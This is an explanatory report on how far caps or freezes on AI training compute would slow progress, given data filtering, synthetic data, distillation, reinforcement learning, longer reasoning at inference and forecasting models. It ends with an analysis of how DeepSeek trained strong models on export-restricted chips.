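In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether filtering eventually stops helping. They trained models of various sizes on samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with and without filtering. Small models did better with filtered text, but models that were large enough and trained for long enough did better with unfiltered text. Extrapolating to an archive of 240 trillion tokens, they estimate that training on all of it would beat training on text selected by a standard filter at about 10^30 FLOP. That is 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pre-training runs so far, and 10,000 times what a cap of 10^26 FLOP would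 allow.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025), however, finds no clear relationship between compute and the best threshold in similar experiments with a different filter. If the other results are right, filtering helps more at smaller scales, unlike the transformer, so tightening a cap would make filtering more valuable. A cap would hardly restrict the filtering itself, since simple programs can sort the pages.

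Filtering can only find good text that already exists. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that paying experts for demonstrations has broadly the same limit, because it draws on knowledge people already have. To go beyond the best human work, developers would have to generate better data, which takes compute.

### Synthetic data and its teacher

The simplest synthetic data is existing text that a language model has rewritten, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that, when the data budget was large, models trained on a mix of one-third rewrites and two-thirds natural text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on natural text alone. Training only on rewrites was no faster than training on natural text. Using a rewriting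 model with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts the compute used for rewriting as part of the budget. Rewriting takes about 4 FLOP per rewriter parameter for each rewritten token, half to read the original and half to write the new version, while training takes 6 per model parameter for each token. Even so, the best share of rewrites for general web text rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, a 32% share makes rewriting about 18% of the total compute. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives a similar figure, 19%, for a different method and a model with 1.1 billion parameters.

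These percentages leave out the compute used to train a ready-made rewriter. In one experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained a model with 10^22 FLOP on text that included rewrites by a model trained with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If a cap counted the rewriter's training, the new model's total would rise twelvefold, to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

That new model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, but was slightly worse on average. In a second experiment, Roberts and colleagues trained models on only 5 billion tokens of natural text, plus rewrites by a model of the same size that had been trained on the same text with less compute. The new models beat both their rewriters and the best models trained on the natural text alone. So useful synthetic data doesn't always have to come from a larger model, and developers under a cap could benefit somewhat from rewriting their own data.

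Distillation depends more heavily on the teacher. In its standard form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which are more informative than the one token that came next. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary training, using students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation saved compute if the teacher already existed or would have other uses, and if the student's training run was not too long. Ordinary training was better if the teacher had to be trained just to produce one student. Given enough compute or data, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation.

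Improving the teacher model helped the student only up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer imitate the teacher well and performed worse.

Under a cap, distillation would therefore reduce the compute needed to reproduce known capabilities, especially if stronger models from before the cap were still available. Copying alone would not produce a model better than the best teacher developers were allowed to use. Some students in these experiments outperformed their teachers, but they had fresh text, more capacity or longer training. Under a single-run cap, a developer might exploit this by training a teacher at the limit and then, in a separate run, a student at the limit. The student could well be somewhat better. These experiments cover only one such step, so they are weak evidence that repeating it many times would keep producing better models.

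### Why reinforcement learning needs a good start

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat what worked in successful attempts, so the model gains nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of success, the model will solve 56% of the problems at least once. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it will solve only 0.16% of them, and almost all of the compute is wasted.

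AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, learned by playing itself, starting from random moves. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) says this isn't yet practical for language models, because they have so many possible outputs that a random one almost never earns a reward. Pre-training gets the model to the point where it sometimes succeeds.

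A model needs little pretraining before reinforcement learning can improve it on easy problems, though harder problems require a stronger starting model. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that 4 billion tokens, or about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, was enough pretraining for reinforcement learning to work on a model with 1 billion parameters. It raised the model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from about 2% to 18%, although some repeat runs from such early starting points failed to improve.

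A cap on pre-training would be more restrictive if reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) says this view of reinforcement learning is prominent and is based on the finding that the original model often catches up with the trained one if both get enough attempts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results. The trained model usually did better with one attempt but solved fewer problems than the original when both had 1,024. On one planning task where the original rarely succeeded, however, training raised the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that training sometimes led the model to choose correct moves it had almost never chosen before. Reinforcement learning can apparently extend what a model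 does in practice, but how much varies with the task and the original model.

The chess models' prediction error before reinforcement learning was a good guide to their performance after it, and models with more pre-training gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A tight cap would therefore reduce both the quality of the starting model and the gains from reinforcement learning.

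### What more reinforcement learning buys

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance rises with reinforcement-learning compute, C. They found an S-shaped curve:

gain = maximum gain / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C_mid is the compute at which the model achieves half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. For the paper's best recipe, B was about 2, so going from a fifth to four-fifths of the possible gain took about four times as much compute. Compute beyond that point added little because performance was close to its ceiling.

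Better methods raised the ceiling itself. In one early test, doing a single step of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% of problems solved to 61%. A larger, mixture-of-experts model also overtook the best result of an 8-billion-parameter model, using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Some methods that looked best in short runs had lower ceilings, but Khatri and colleagues could usually identify these by fitting the curve to the early part of a run. A cap on single runs would therefore still allow plenty of research on these methods.

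The philosopher Toby Ord made a more pessimistic estimate of the returns in October 2025, using OpenAI's published charts for its early reasoning models, o1 and o3. He calculated that raising accuracy on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Matching the benefit of 100 times more pre-training, about the gap between successive GPT generations, might take a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. These multiples are much larger than a factor of four, but the two estimates measure different things. Khatri and colleagues tracked one model on problems like those it had practised on, while Ord looked at a separate benchmark and had to read the slope from charts with no figures for compute. Ord's estimate also covers only the benefit of more compute, not how much better methods or practice problems could add.

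According to Ord, the early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers had started from almost none. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. But a chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had used about the same amount for each. At that ratio, using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

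The same arithmetic applies under a cap that counts all training. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the allowance, a developer can increase it tenfold and lose only 9% of its pre-training compute. If it already takes half, doubling it would leave no compute for pre-training. Shifting compute toward reinforcement learning would thus give a large but limited gain, after which developers would need better methods. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the best share for reinforcement learning in their smallest chess model rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) likewise gives pre-training the largest share of a fixed budget.

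OpenAI has shown that this kind of shift can work at the frontier. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A cap on pre-training alone would not have counted the extra post-training, so a cap's effect depends heavily on whether it covers post-training too.

### Paying for capability when the model is used

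Reinforcement learning also taught models to make good use of long chains of reasoning. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the combined benefit in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They used the relationship between training compute and benchmark scores in a family of ordinary models to estimate how much more compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model probably built from it. GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its training compute to match o1 on a test of graduate-level science. Across several pairs of models and three benchmarks, the estimate was around 10×, with a range of 1× to 100×. The reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the ordinary ones.

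Ho and Berg compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude to separate the effects of extra training and longer thinking. They found that the two contributed about equally, which on a logarithmic scale makes each worth about 3×. The estimate is rough because they had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. The gain also depends on how long the model thinks.

Longer reasoning uses extra compute for every answer, and a cap on training would not count that compute. The newer Claude wrote 10 to 20 times more tokens with extended thinking. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token answer and 3 × 10^15 for one of 15,000 tokens. If the model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, two billion of the longer answers would use as much compute as its training.

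Ord cites two estimates that using 1,000 times more compute per answer improves a model's answers about as much as using 100 times more training compute. At that rate, developers could offset a hundredfold tightening of a cap by using 2 × 10^17 FLOP on each answer that used to take 2 × 10^14. One H100 at full speed could do that in a little over three minutes. The expense would be small for a difficult research problem but far too high for most everyday questions, because a billion such answers would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, twice as much as a training run at a 10^26 FLOP cap. Longer reasoning would therefore weaken a training cap most in the few uses where people will pay a lot for a better answer.

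The benefit varies by task. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked. Gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can easily check answers during training, and small in fiction writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken.

Developers can also turn longer reasoning back into training data. A model might spend a long time solving a problem, and its successor might then learn to reach the same answer quickly. Forethought expects AI systems to produce data beyond the best human work this way, though more slowly than developers can now collect data from people. Most of the compute would go into the reasoning, before the successor's training began. A cap on the final training run alone would not count that compute, whereas a cap on total compute would make developers divide their compute between producing this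 data, running experiments and training the next model.

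## How much would progress slow if compute stopped growing?

If developers' total compute stopped growing, training efficiency would probably keep improving, but by less each year. Forecasters estimate the slowdown with an equation economists use for research in general. If efficiency has been growing 3× a year, the equation gives a gain of roughly 6- to 14-fold in the five years after a complete freeze, compared with 243-fold on the old trend. Under the same equation, a cap on individual training runs slows progress much less, because developers can still add compute for experiments.

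### The ideas-production model

Whitfill and colleagues take the equation from a 1995 paper on economic growth by Charles Jones. A stands for training efficiency and E for experiment compute, and the equation gives the speed at which A rises:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ sets how much extra compute helps. If λ is 1, twice the experiment compute brings improvements twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller, perhaps because some experiments duplicate others. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

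growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Unless developers add compute, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate if β is 1 and cuts it by 29% if β is 0.5.

In practice developers have added compute quickly and steadily. Growth in E pushes the growth rate of A up, growth in A pulls it down, and after a while the two balance. They balance when E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

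These are continuous growth rates, so growth of 3× a year is a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. If λ and β are equal, efficiency grows as fast as experiment compute.

Now suppose a government freezes E. The equation then makes A^β rise by the same amount every year. If g is the growth rate of A when the freeze begins, A^β grows by a factor of 1 + βgt in t years, and therefore:

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

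If g = 1.10, efficiency rises 6.5-fold over five years when β is 1 (βgt = 5.5) and about 14-fold when β is 0.5 (βgt = 2.75, and 3.75² ≈ 14). The table adds a lower value of β and a case in which experiment compute keeps growing at half its old rate (1.7× a year if it had been growing 3×).

| Experiment compute over five years | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 6.5× | 14× | 26× |
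| Growing at half the old rate | 30× | 48× | 69× |
| Growing at the old rate | 243× | 243× | 243× |

A freeze has almost no effect at first, because developers keep all the chips they already have. With β at 1, efficiency improves 2.1× in the first year, 1.5× in the second and 1.2× in the fifth. Progress never stops, but each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before.

Nobody knows β well. Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, 2026) lets it range from 0.3 to 1 and describes the parameter values as educated guesses. The historical record doesn't help much, because steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of λ to β. If compute and efficiency have both grown 3× a year, λ = β = 1 fits the record exactly as well as λ = β = 0.5. The two pairs make different predictions only when the growth rate of compute changes, and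 Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's R&D compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025.

If the equation is right, a long freeze would hold efficiency gains to a fairly narrow range, even though the starting rate is very uncertain. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the old trend would raise efficiency 100,000-fold in five years, but a freeze with β at 1 would limit the gain to 12.5-fold. At the 1.57× a year that Patel and Han found in small models, the gain would be 9.5-fold on the old trend and 3.3-fold under the freeze.

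### A freeze compared with a cap on single runs

A freeze stops the growth of both training and experiment compute, while a cap on single runs stops only the growth of training compute. Suppose that training compute, experiment compute and efficiency have all been growing 3× a year. Without a cap, effective compute would grow 59,049-fold in five years, with bigger runs and better methods each contributing a factor of 243. Under a single-run cap, it would still grow 243-fold from better methods. Under a complete freeze, it would grow between 6.5-fold (β = 1) and 14-fold (β = 0.5).

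Developers could also shift compute to experiments from final training runs, which they could no longer enlarge. That would help only slightly, since final runs seem to take about a tenth of a leading lab's R&D compute.

This is why people who mainly want to slow algorithmic progress tend to favour limits on total compute. felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute, with a progressive tax below it, and keeps the cap on individual runs as a backstop against evasion.

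The 243-fold figure is probably too high for a single-run cap. If companies bought fewer chips because of the cap and E grew at half the old rate, the gain would be 30- to 48-fold. The equation also leaves out scale dependence, so the figure holds only if none of the measured 3× a year came from using old methods in bigger runs.

### A forecast for slower compute growth

In November 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used the equation to forecast time horizons, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. They studied what would happen if compute growth slowed for ordinary commercial reasons, but their reasoning also applies to a cap.

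They assumed that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, that experiment compute is the only input to algorithmic progress, and that training and experiment compute keep a fixed ratio. They also took as given that time horizons and OpenAI's total R&D compute had both grown exponentially since 2019. Together, these premises imply that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, so does that of time horizons, because training runs grow more slowly and algorithms improve more slowly.

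The theory predicts that plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family of models that share their algorithms, with the same slope in every family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They had a rough direct measurement for Llama and otherwise inferred time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on more or less text than was efficient for their size. The lines flattened a little at the top.

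This is reasonable evidence about how bigger training runs affect time horizons. But the algorithms within each family were the same by design, so the study could not test whether experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the assumption that matters most for a cap. Whitfill and colleagues call that assumption contestable and say their results would also fit other models in which the slope is constant.

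The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows noticeably from about 2028. AI systems would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress toward them would come after the slowdown begins.

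Two checks in the appendices move the result in opposite directions. The first adds human researchers as an input. With labour estimated at 67% of OpenAI's research input and λ/β at about 0.95, halving compute growth would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The second assumes diminishing returns to compute, which the flattening lines suggest may occur. This increases the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

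The proportional rule works badly for a complete freeze. It implies that progress would stop on the first day, because it skips the period in which efficiency growth adjusts to the new growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues skip this period because, they argue, it lasts only months when compute is growing fast. When compute isn't growing, the adjustment takes years and accounts for most of the remaining progress. In the version with human researchers, some progress also continues in the long run. If OpenAI's compute froze but its staff kept growing at its recent rate of 1.6× a year, the same estimates imply that efficiency growth would eventually settle at about 1.35× a year.

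In their equation, training compute adds its full growth rate to the growth rate of time horizons, and experiment compute adds 0.95 times its own. A cap on single runs that stopped growth in training compute but didn't affect experiment compute would therefore roughly halve the pace, with horizons doubling about every 14 months instead of every seven.

### What has happened since the forecast

The projected slowdown begins in about 2028, so nobody can check it yet, but horizons already appear to be growing faster than the trend the forecast started from. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons doubled around every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Going from tasks of two and a half hours to tasks of 160 hours, about a working month, takes six doublings, which is almost three and a half years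 at the historical pace and a little over two at the 2025 pace.

More recent estimates are further from the forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3× to 3×. METR guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI labour, which the main forecast leaves out, is already affecting the pace. Whitfill and colleagues said their model would hold only while compute remained the main constraint, so the estimate suggests the forecast may be reaching its limits earlier than its dates imply. The estimate doesn't show that progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because Anthropic has been adding compute throughout.

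Compute growth may also slow without any cap. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying its results. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but building a very large data centre takes one to three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. If the 2025 trend continued, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay that to around 2035. Training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of their compute, which would leave less for experiments.

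A compute freeze reduces progress less if compute growth was going to slow anyway. In the worked example, five years of frozen compute leave efficiency 17 to 37 times lower than it would be on the old trend, but only about 3 to 5 times lower than if experiment compute had grown at half its old rate.

### A freeze in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed model that also treats coding and research judgement as inputs. The model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a leading project's entire coding staff. It then projects progress from there to superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

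Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, used it in 2026 to estimate the effect of a compute freeze and posted the result in a comment on *adam_scholl's Shortform* (2019), a long-running LessWrong thread. Lifland was responding to a guess by another user, habryka, that progress would run at about a quarter of its normal speed if compute stopped growing. Lifland used the parameters of a colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, and assumed that both training and experiment compute stopped growing.

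| Start of freeze | Automated Coder | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |

Lifland then reconstructed the 2027 result by hand. Experiment compute was growing about 3× a year and human labour about 2×, and the group expected these rates to fall to about 2× and 1.5× by 2030. From interviews and surveys, the group estimated that 10 times more experiment compute raises "research effort" about 2.5-fold, while 100 times more coding labour raises it only about twofold. Lifland raised the second estimate to threefold to allow for additional researchers.

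Converted to annual rates, these figures mean that growth in compute multiplies research effort by about 1.4 a year, and growth in labour multiplies it by about 1.15. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the growth in research effort comes from compute. A freeze removes that 70%, so the growth rate of software efficiency gradually falls toward 30% of what it would have been. Lifland judged that it would average about half the normal rate over the first twelve years. Since about half of all progress in the model comes from training compute, which stops growing immediately, overall progress falls to about a quarter of its normal pace.

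The simpler equation from the start of this section gives almost the same average. With Lifland's annual rates, software would make 78% of its normal progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, over the first two years of a freeze, 63% over the first five and 49% over the first twelve.

The size of the slowdown depends on compute's share of research growth, and estimates of that share differ. Leaving AI labour aside, the ranges in METR's note imply a share of 72% to 91%, above Lifland's 70%. The labour estimate for OpenAI that Whitfill and colleagues borrowed implies a little over half if experiment compute grows 3× a year. If compute stopped growing but companies kept hiring at the old pace, efficiency growth would therefore settle somewhere between a tenth and almost half of its normal rate. Hiring might slow too, since Whitfill and colleagues suggest that the same investment drives both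 hiring and compute.

Lifland's reconstruction also ignores automation. AI coders add labour, so a freeze would slow research less. But they also need experiments to run, which would make a freeze slow research more. In the full model, coding labour alone can never raise research effort more than 15-fold.

### Why the date of a freeze matters so much

A freeze in 2027 delays the Automated Coder by about nine years, but the same freeze in 2029 delays it by only about one. This is partly because developers whose compute grows 2× to 3× a year would have 4 to 9 times as much in 2029 as in 2027, and a freeze would let them keep all of it.

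The freeze takes full effect only gradually, which accounts for much of the rest. At the start of 2029, the Automated Coder is only about 1.2 years away at normal speed. Progress from larger training runs stops at once, but software still improves at close to its normal rate, so the remaining distance takes about 2.2 years. At the start of 2027, more than three years of normal progress remain, which is long enough for the shortage of experiment compute to become serious and slow progress further.

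Since Lifland made the calculation, the group has moved its forecasts for these milestones much earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", a later milestone at which human researchers become obsolete, would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. On those forecasts, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come at least as late in the process as the 2029 freeze did in the original calculation, so the same reasoning would now give a delay of something like a year instead of nine.

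These new forecasts could be wrong, and the model behind the freeze calculation has performed poorly. Lifland and colleagues use METR's estimate to infer that AI had sped up progress by 1.7×. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at under 4%. Because the model underestimated AI's contribution, it may also be wrong about the effect of a freeze, though the direction of the error isn't obvious because AI workers use compute themselves.

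A newer estimate from the group suggests that even measures stronger than a freeze would now cause only modest delays. Dean and Larsen calculate that if companies limited capabilities work to 15% of their compute from January 2027, the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would be delayed by about a year. Their hypothetical company starts with 64% of its compute on capabilities work, so the limit would cut that compute more than fourfold. Under the rule that 10 times the compute brings 2.5 times the research effort, effort would immediately fall by more than 40%.

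However, an earlier start has a drawback. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that holding capabilities work to a constant share of compute gains most of its extra time while AI systems are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when the risks are greater and the systems can help more with safety research.

A compute freeze takes time to have the same effect as a cut. If experiment compute would otherwise have grown 3× a year, a developer whose compute is frozen would take about 16 months to fall as far behind the trend as Dean and Larsen's company would on the first day. When the Automated Coder seemed to be more than three years away, there was time for a freeze to have that effect. If it is now less than a year away, developers would reach it before the freeze had slowed them that much.

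## How did Chinese developers train strong models with fewer chips?

Chinese developers did this mostly by training models that use only a small fraction of their parameters on each token. DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, took about an eleventh as many chip-hours to train as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and did better on most tests. Nearly all of that saving came from doing fewer operations. DeepSeek's other engineering either kept its chips, which had slower connections, about as productive as Meta's or made the finished model cheaper to run.

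In October 2022 the US government barred sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading training chips of the time. The rule applied to chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia made the H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections. The government banned the H800 too in October 2023. By the time DeepSeek trained V3, Chinese companies could legally import only much weaker Nvidia chips, such as the H20, but they could keep using the H800s they had. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the H800's NVLink, which connects the eight chips in a server, runs at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the H100's 900. Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, but language models hardly use it, and the H800 has the same rated speed as the H100 for the arithmetic that matters in training.

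### Where the saving came from

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, including 2.664 million for pre-training. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with 30.84 million H100 GPU hours for Llama 3.1 405B. The rule that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token explains the difference, because for a mixture-of-experts model such as V3 it counts only the parameters the model uses on a given token.

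| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 2.788 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) | 11.1 |

Llama and V3 differ in training operations by almost the same factor as in GPU-hours. Llama uses all its parameters on every token, whereas V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. If V3 had used all of them, its pre-training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than Llama's.

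An H800 at DeepSeek therefore did about as many useful operations per hour as an H100 at Meta. Both ran at roughly a third of their rated speed. The rule of thumb leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another. Zhao and colleagues include them and get 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama. Their count reduces the gap in total operations to about tenfold and puts DeepSeek slightly ahead of Meta in operations per chip per hour.

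Sanderson and colleagues mention that some people doubt DeepSeek's training figures, but the reported hours are at least plausible. To process 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have had to run at about 39% of its rated speed, which matches the rate Zhao and colleagues measured on DeepSeek's cluster. Outsiders can count V3's parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they can't verify the number of tokens.

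DeepSeek also tested both models before post-training, using the same methods. V3 scored 87.1 on MMLU against Llama's 84.4, and 61.6 against 49.0 on competition mathematics, but V3's error in predicting ordinary text was about 1% higher. DeepSeek had increased the share of mathematics and code in its training text, which probably explains part of V3's lead in mathematics. Text prediction is probably the fairer comparison, and by that measure V3 roughly matched Llama with about a tenth of the compute.

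Using fewer parameters per token could account for most of that gain. Tian and colleagues found a 7× advantage at 10^22 FLOP, which would grow to about 12× at V3's training compute if their formula still held. However, V3 used more than 100 times as much compute, so this is a long extrapolation, and better data may also have contributed to the gain.

### Choosing among experts

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately after the attention step. In all but the first three of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek divided this block into 257 small networks, called experts. One expert processes every token. A router scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token, and the model runs only the eight with the highest scores and combines their outputs.

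A router can repeatedly choose the same few experts, which leaves the others untrained and their chips idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead slightly lowered the selection scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raised those of underused ones. In a test on a model with 229 billion parameters, using this method instead of the penalty raised accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 70.7% to 74.5% but lowered the MMLU score by about a point.

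DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the token after next. In a similar test, the extra task raised the share of programming problems solved from 44.5% to 53.7%, but barely changed the error in predicting text. Both methods improve capability with roughly the same training compute, although the gains vary by benchmark.

### Keeping slower chips busy

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed and also reduces the memory and communication required. The number of operations stays the same, so this saves time and hardware but not FLOP.

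Eight bits can represent only 256 values, so if many numbers share a scale, one unusually large number can force the rest to round to nearly zero. DeepSeek therefore gave each group of 128 intermediate results its own scale. The H800 also loses precision when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products, so DeepSeek moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. In trial runs on two smaller models, prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

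Communication between chips was the other problem. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so each token's data had to travel to the chips that held its chosen experts. Without special measures, this communication would have taken about as long as the arithmetic.

The links between servers carry about 50 gigabytes per second for each chip, while the H800's NVLink, which connects chips within a server, carries 160 in practice. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers. A chip sent the token's data once to each of those servers, and NVLink then carried it to the chips holding the selected experts.

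DeepSeek hid most of the remaining delay with a schedule called DualPipe. Each chip handled two small batches at once, doing the arithmetic for one while data for the other was in transit. To make this work, 20 of each chip's 132 processors had to manage communication instead of doing arithmetic. DeepSeek also avoided splitting individual multiplications across several chips during training, a common technique that relies heavily on fast NVLink connections.

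DeepSeek's chips did about as many operations per hour as Meta's, even though DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic, which can be twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used. This suggests that the overheads of running a mixture-of-experts model on H800s offset much of the speedup.

### Saving memory with latent attention

While generating text, a language model stores information about earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process them again. The cache can become very large because attention uses many "heads", which capture different relationships between tokens, and each head normally needs its own entries.

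V3 has 128 heads in each layer, and an ordinary design would cache 32,768 numbers per token per layer. Multi-head latent attention compresses these into 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct what each head needs, and adds 64 more to record the token's position. Zhao and colleagues report that V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token across all layers, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, even though Llama saves some memory by sharing entries between heads. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3's cache would take 7 gigabytes and Llama's would take 52.

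A smaller cache lets a company serve more users with the same chips, but it saves little or no training compute. DeepSeek says that latent attention makes inference efficient and that its mixture-of-experts design makes training economical.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million GPU hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million. It said this excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out staff costs and the training of the DeepSeek-R1 model that generated some of V3's post-training examples.

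The reported training cost excludes the price of buying the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would have needed about 57 days to complete the training. At an illustrative $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million.

The research could easily have cost several times as much as the final run. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute spending at DeepSeek as at the three companies Denain and Wu compared (9.6% to 22.6%), DeepSeek would have spent about $25 million to $58 million on R&D compute for V3. The $5.6 million figure is still useful for comparing final runs, since Llama's would have cost about $62 million at the same hourly price.

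### The 2026 models

DeepSeek has since trained models that use an even smaller share of their parameters on each token, but it trained them on far more text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two of them, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a third. The last column of this table uses the same rule of thumb as before.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
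|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion, plus lookup tables | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less compute to train than V3, but DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, before post-training, beat V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most benchmarks. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, so DeepSeek's progress has not come from efficiency alone. DeepSeek estimated that, in reasoning, V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models.

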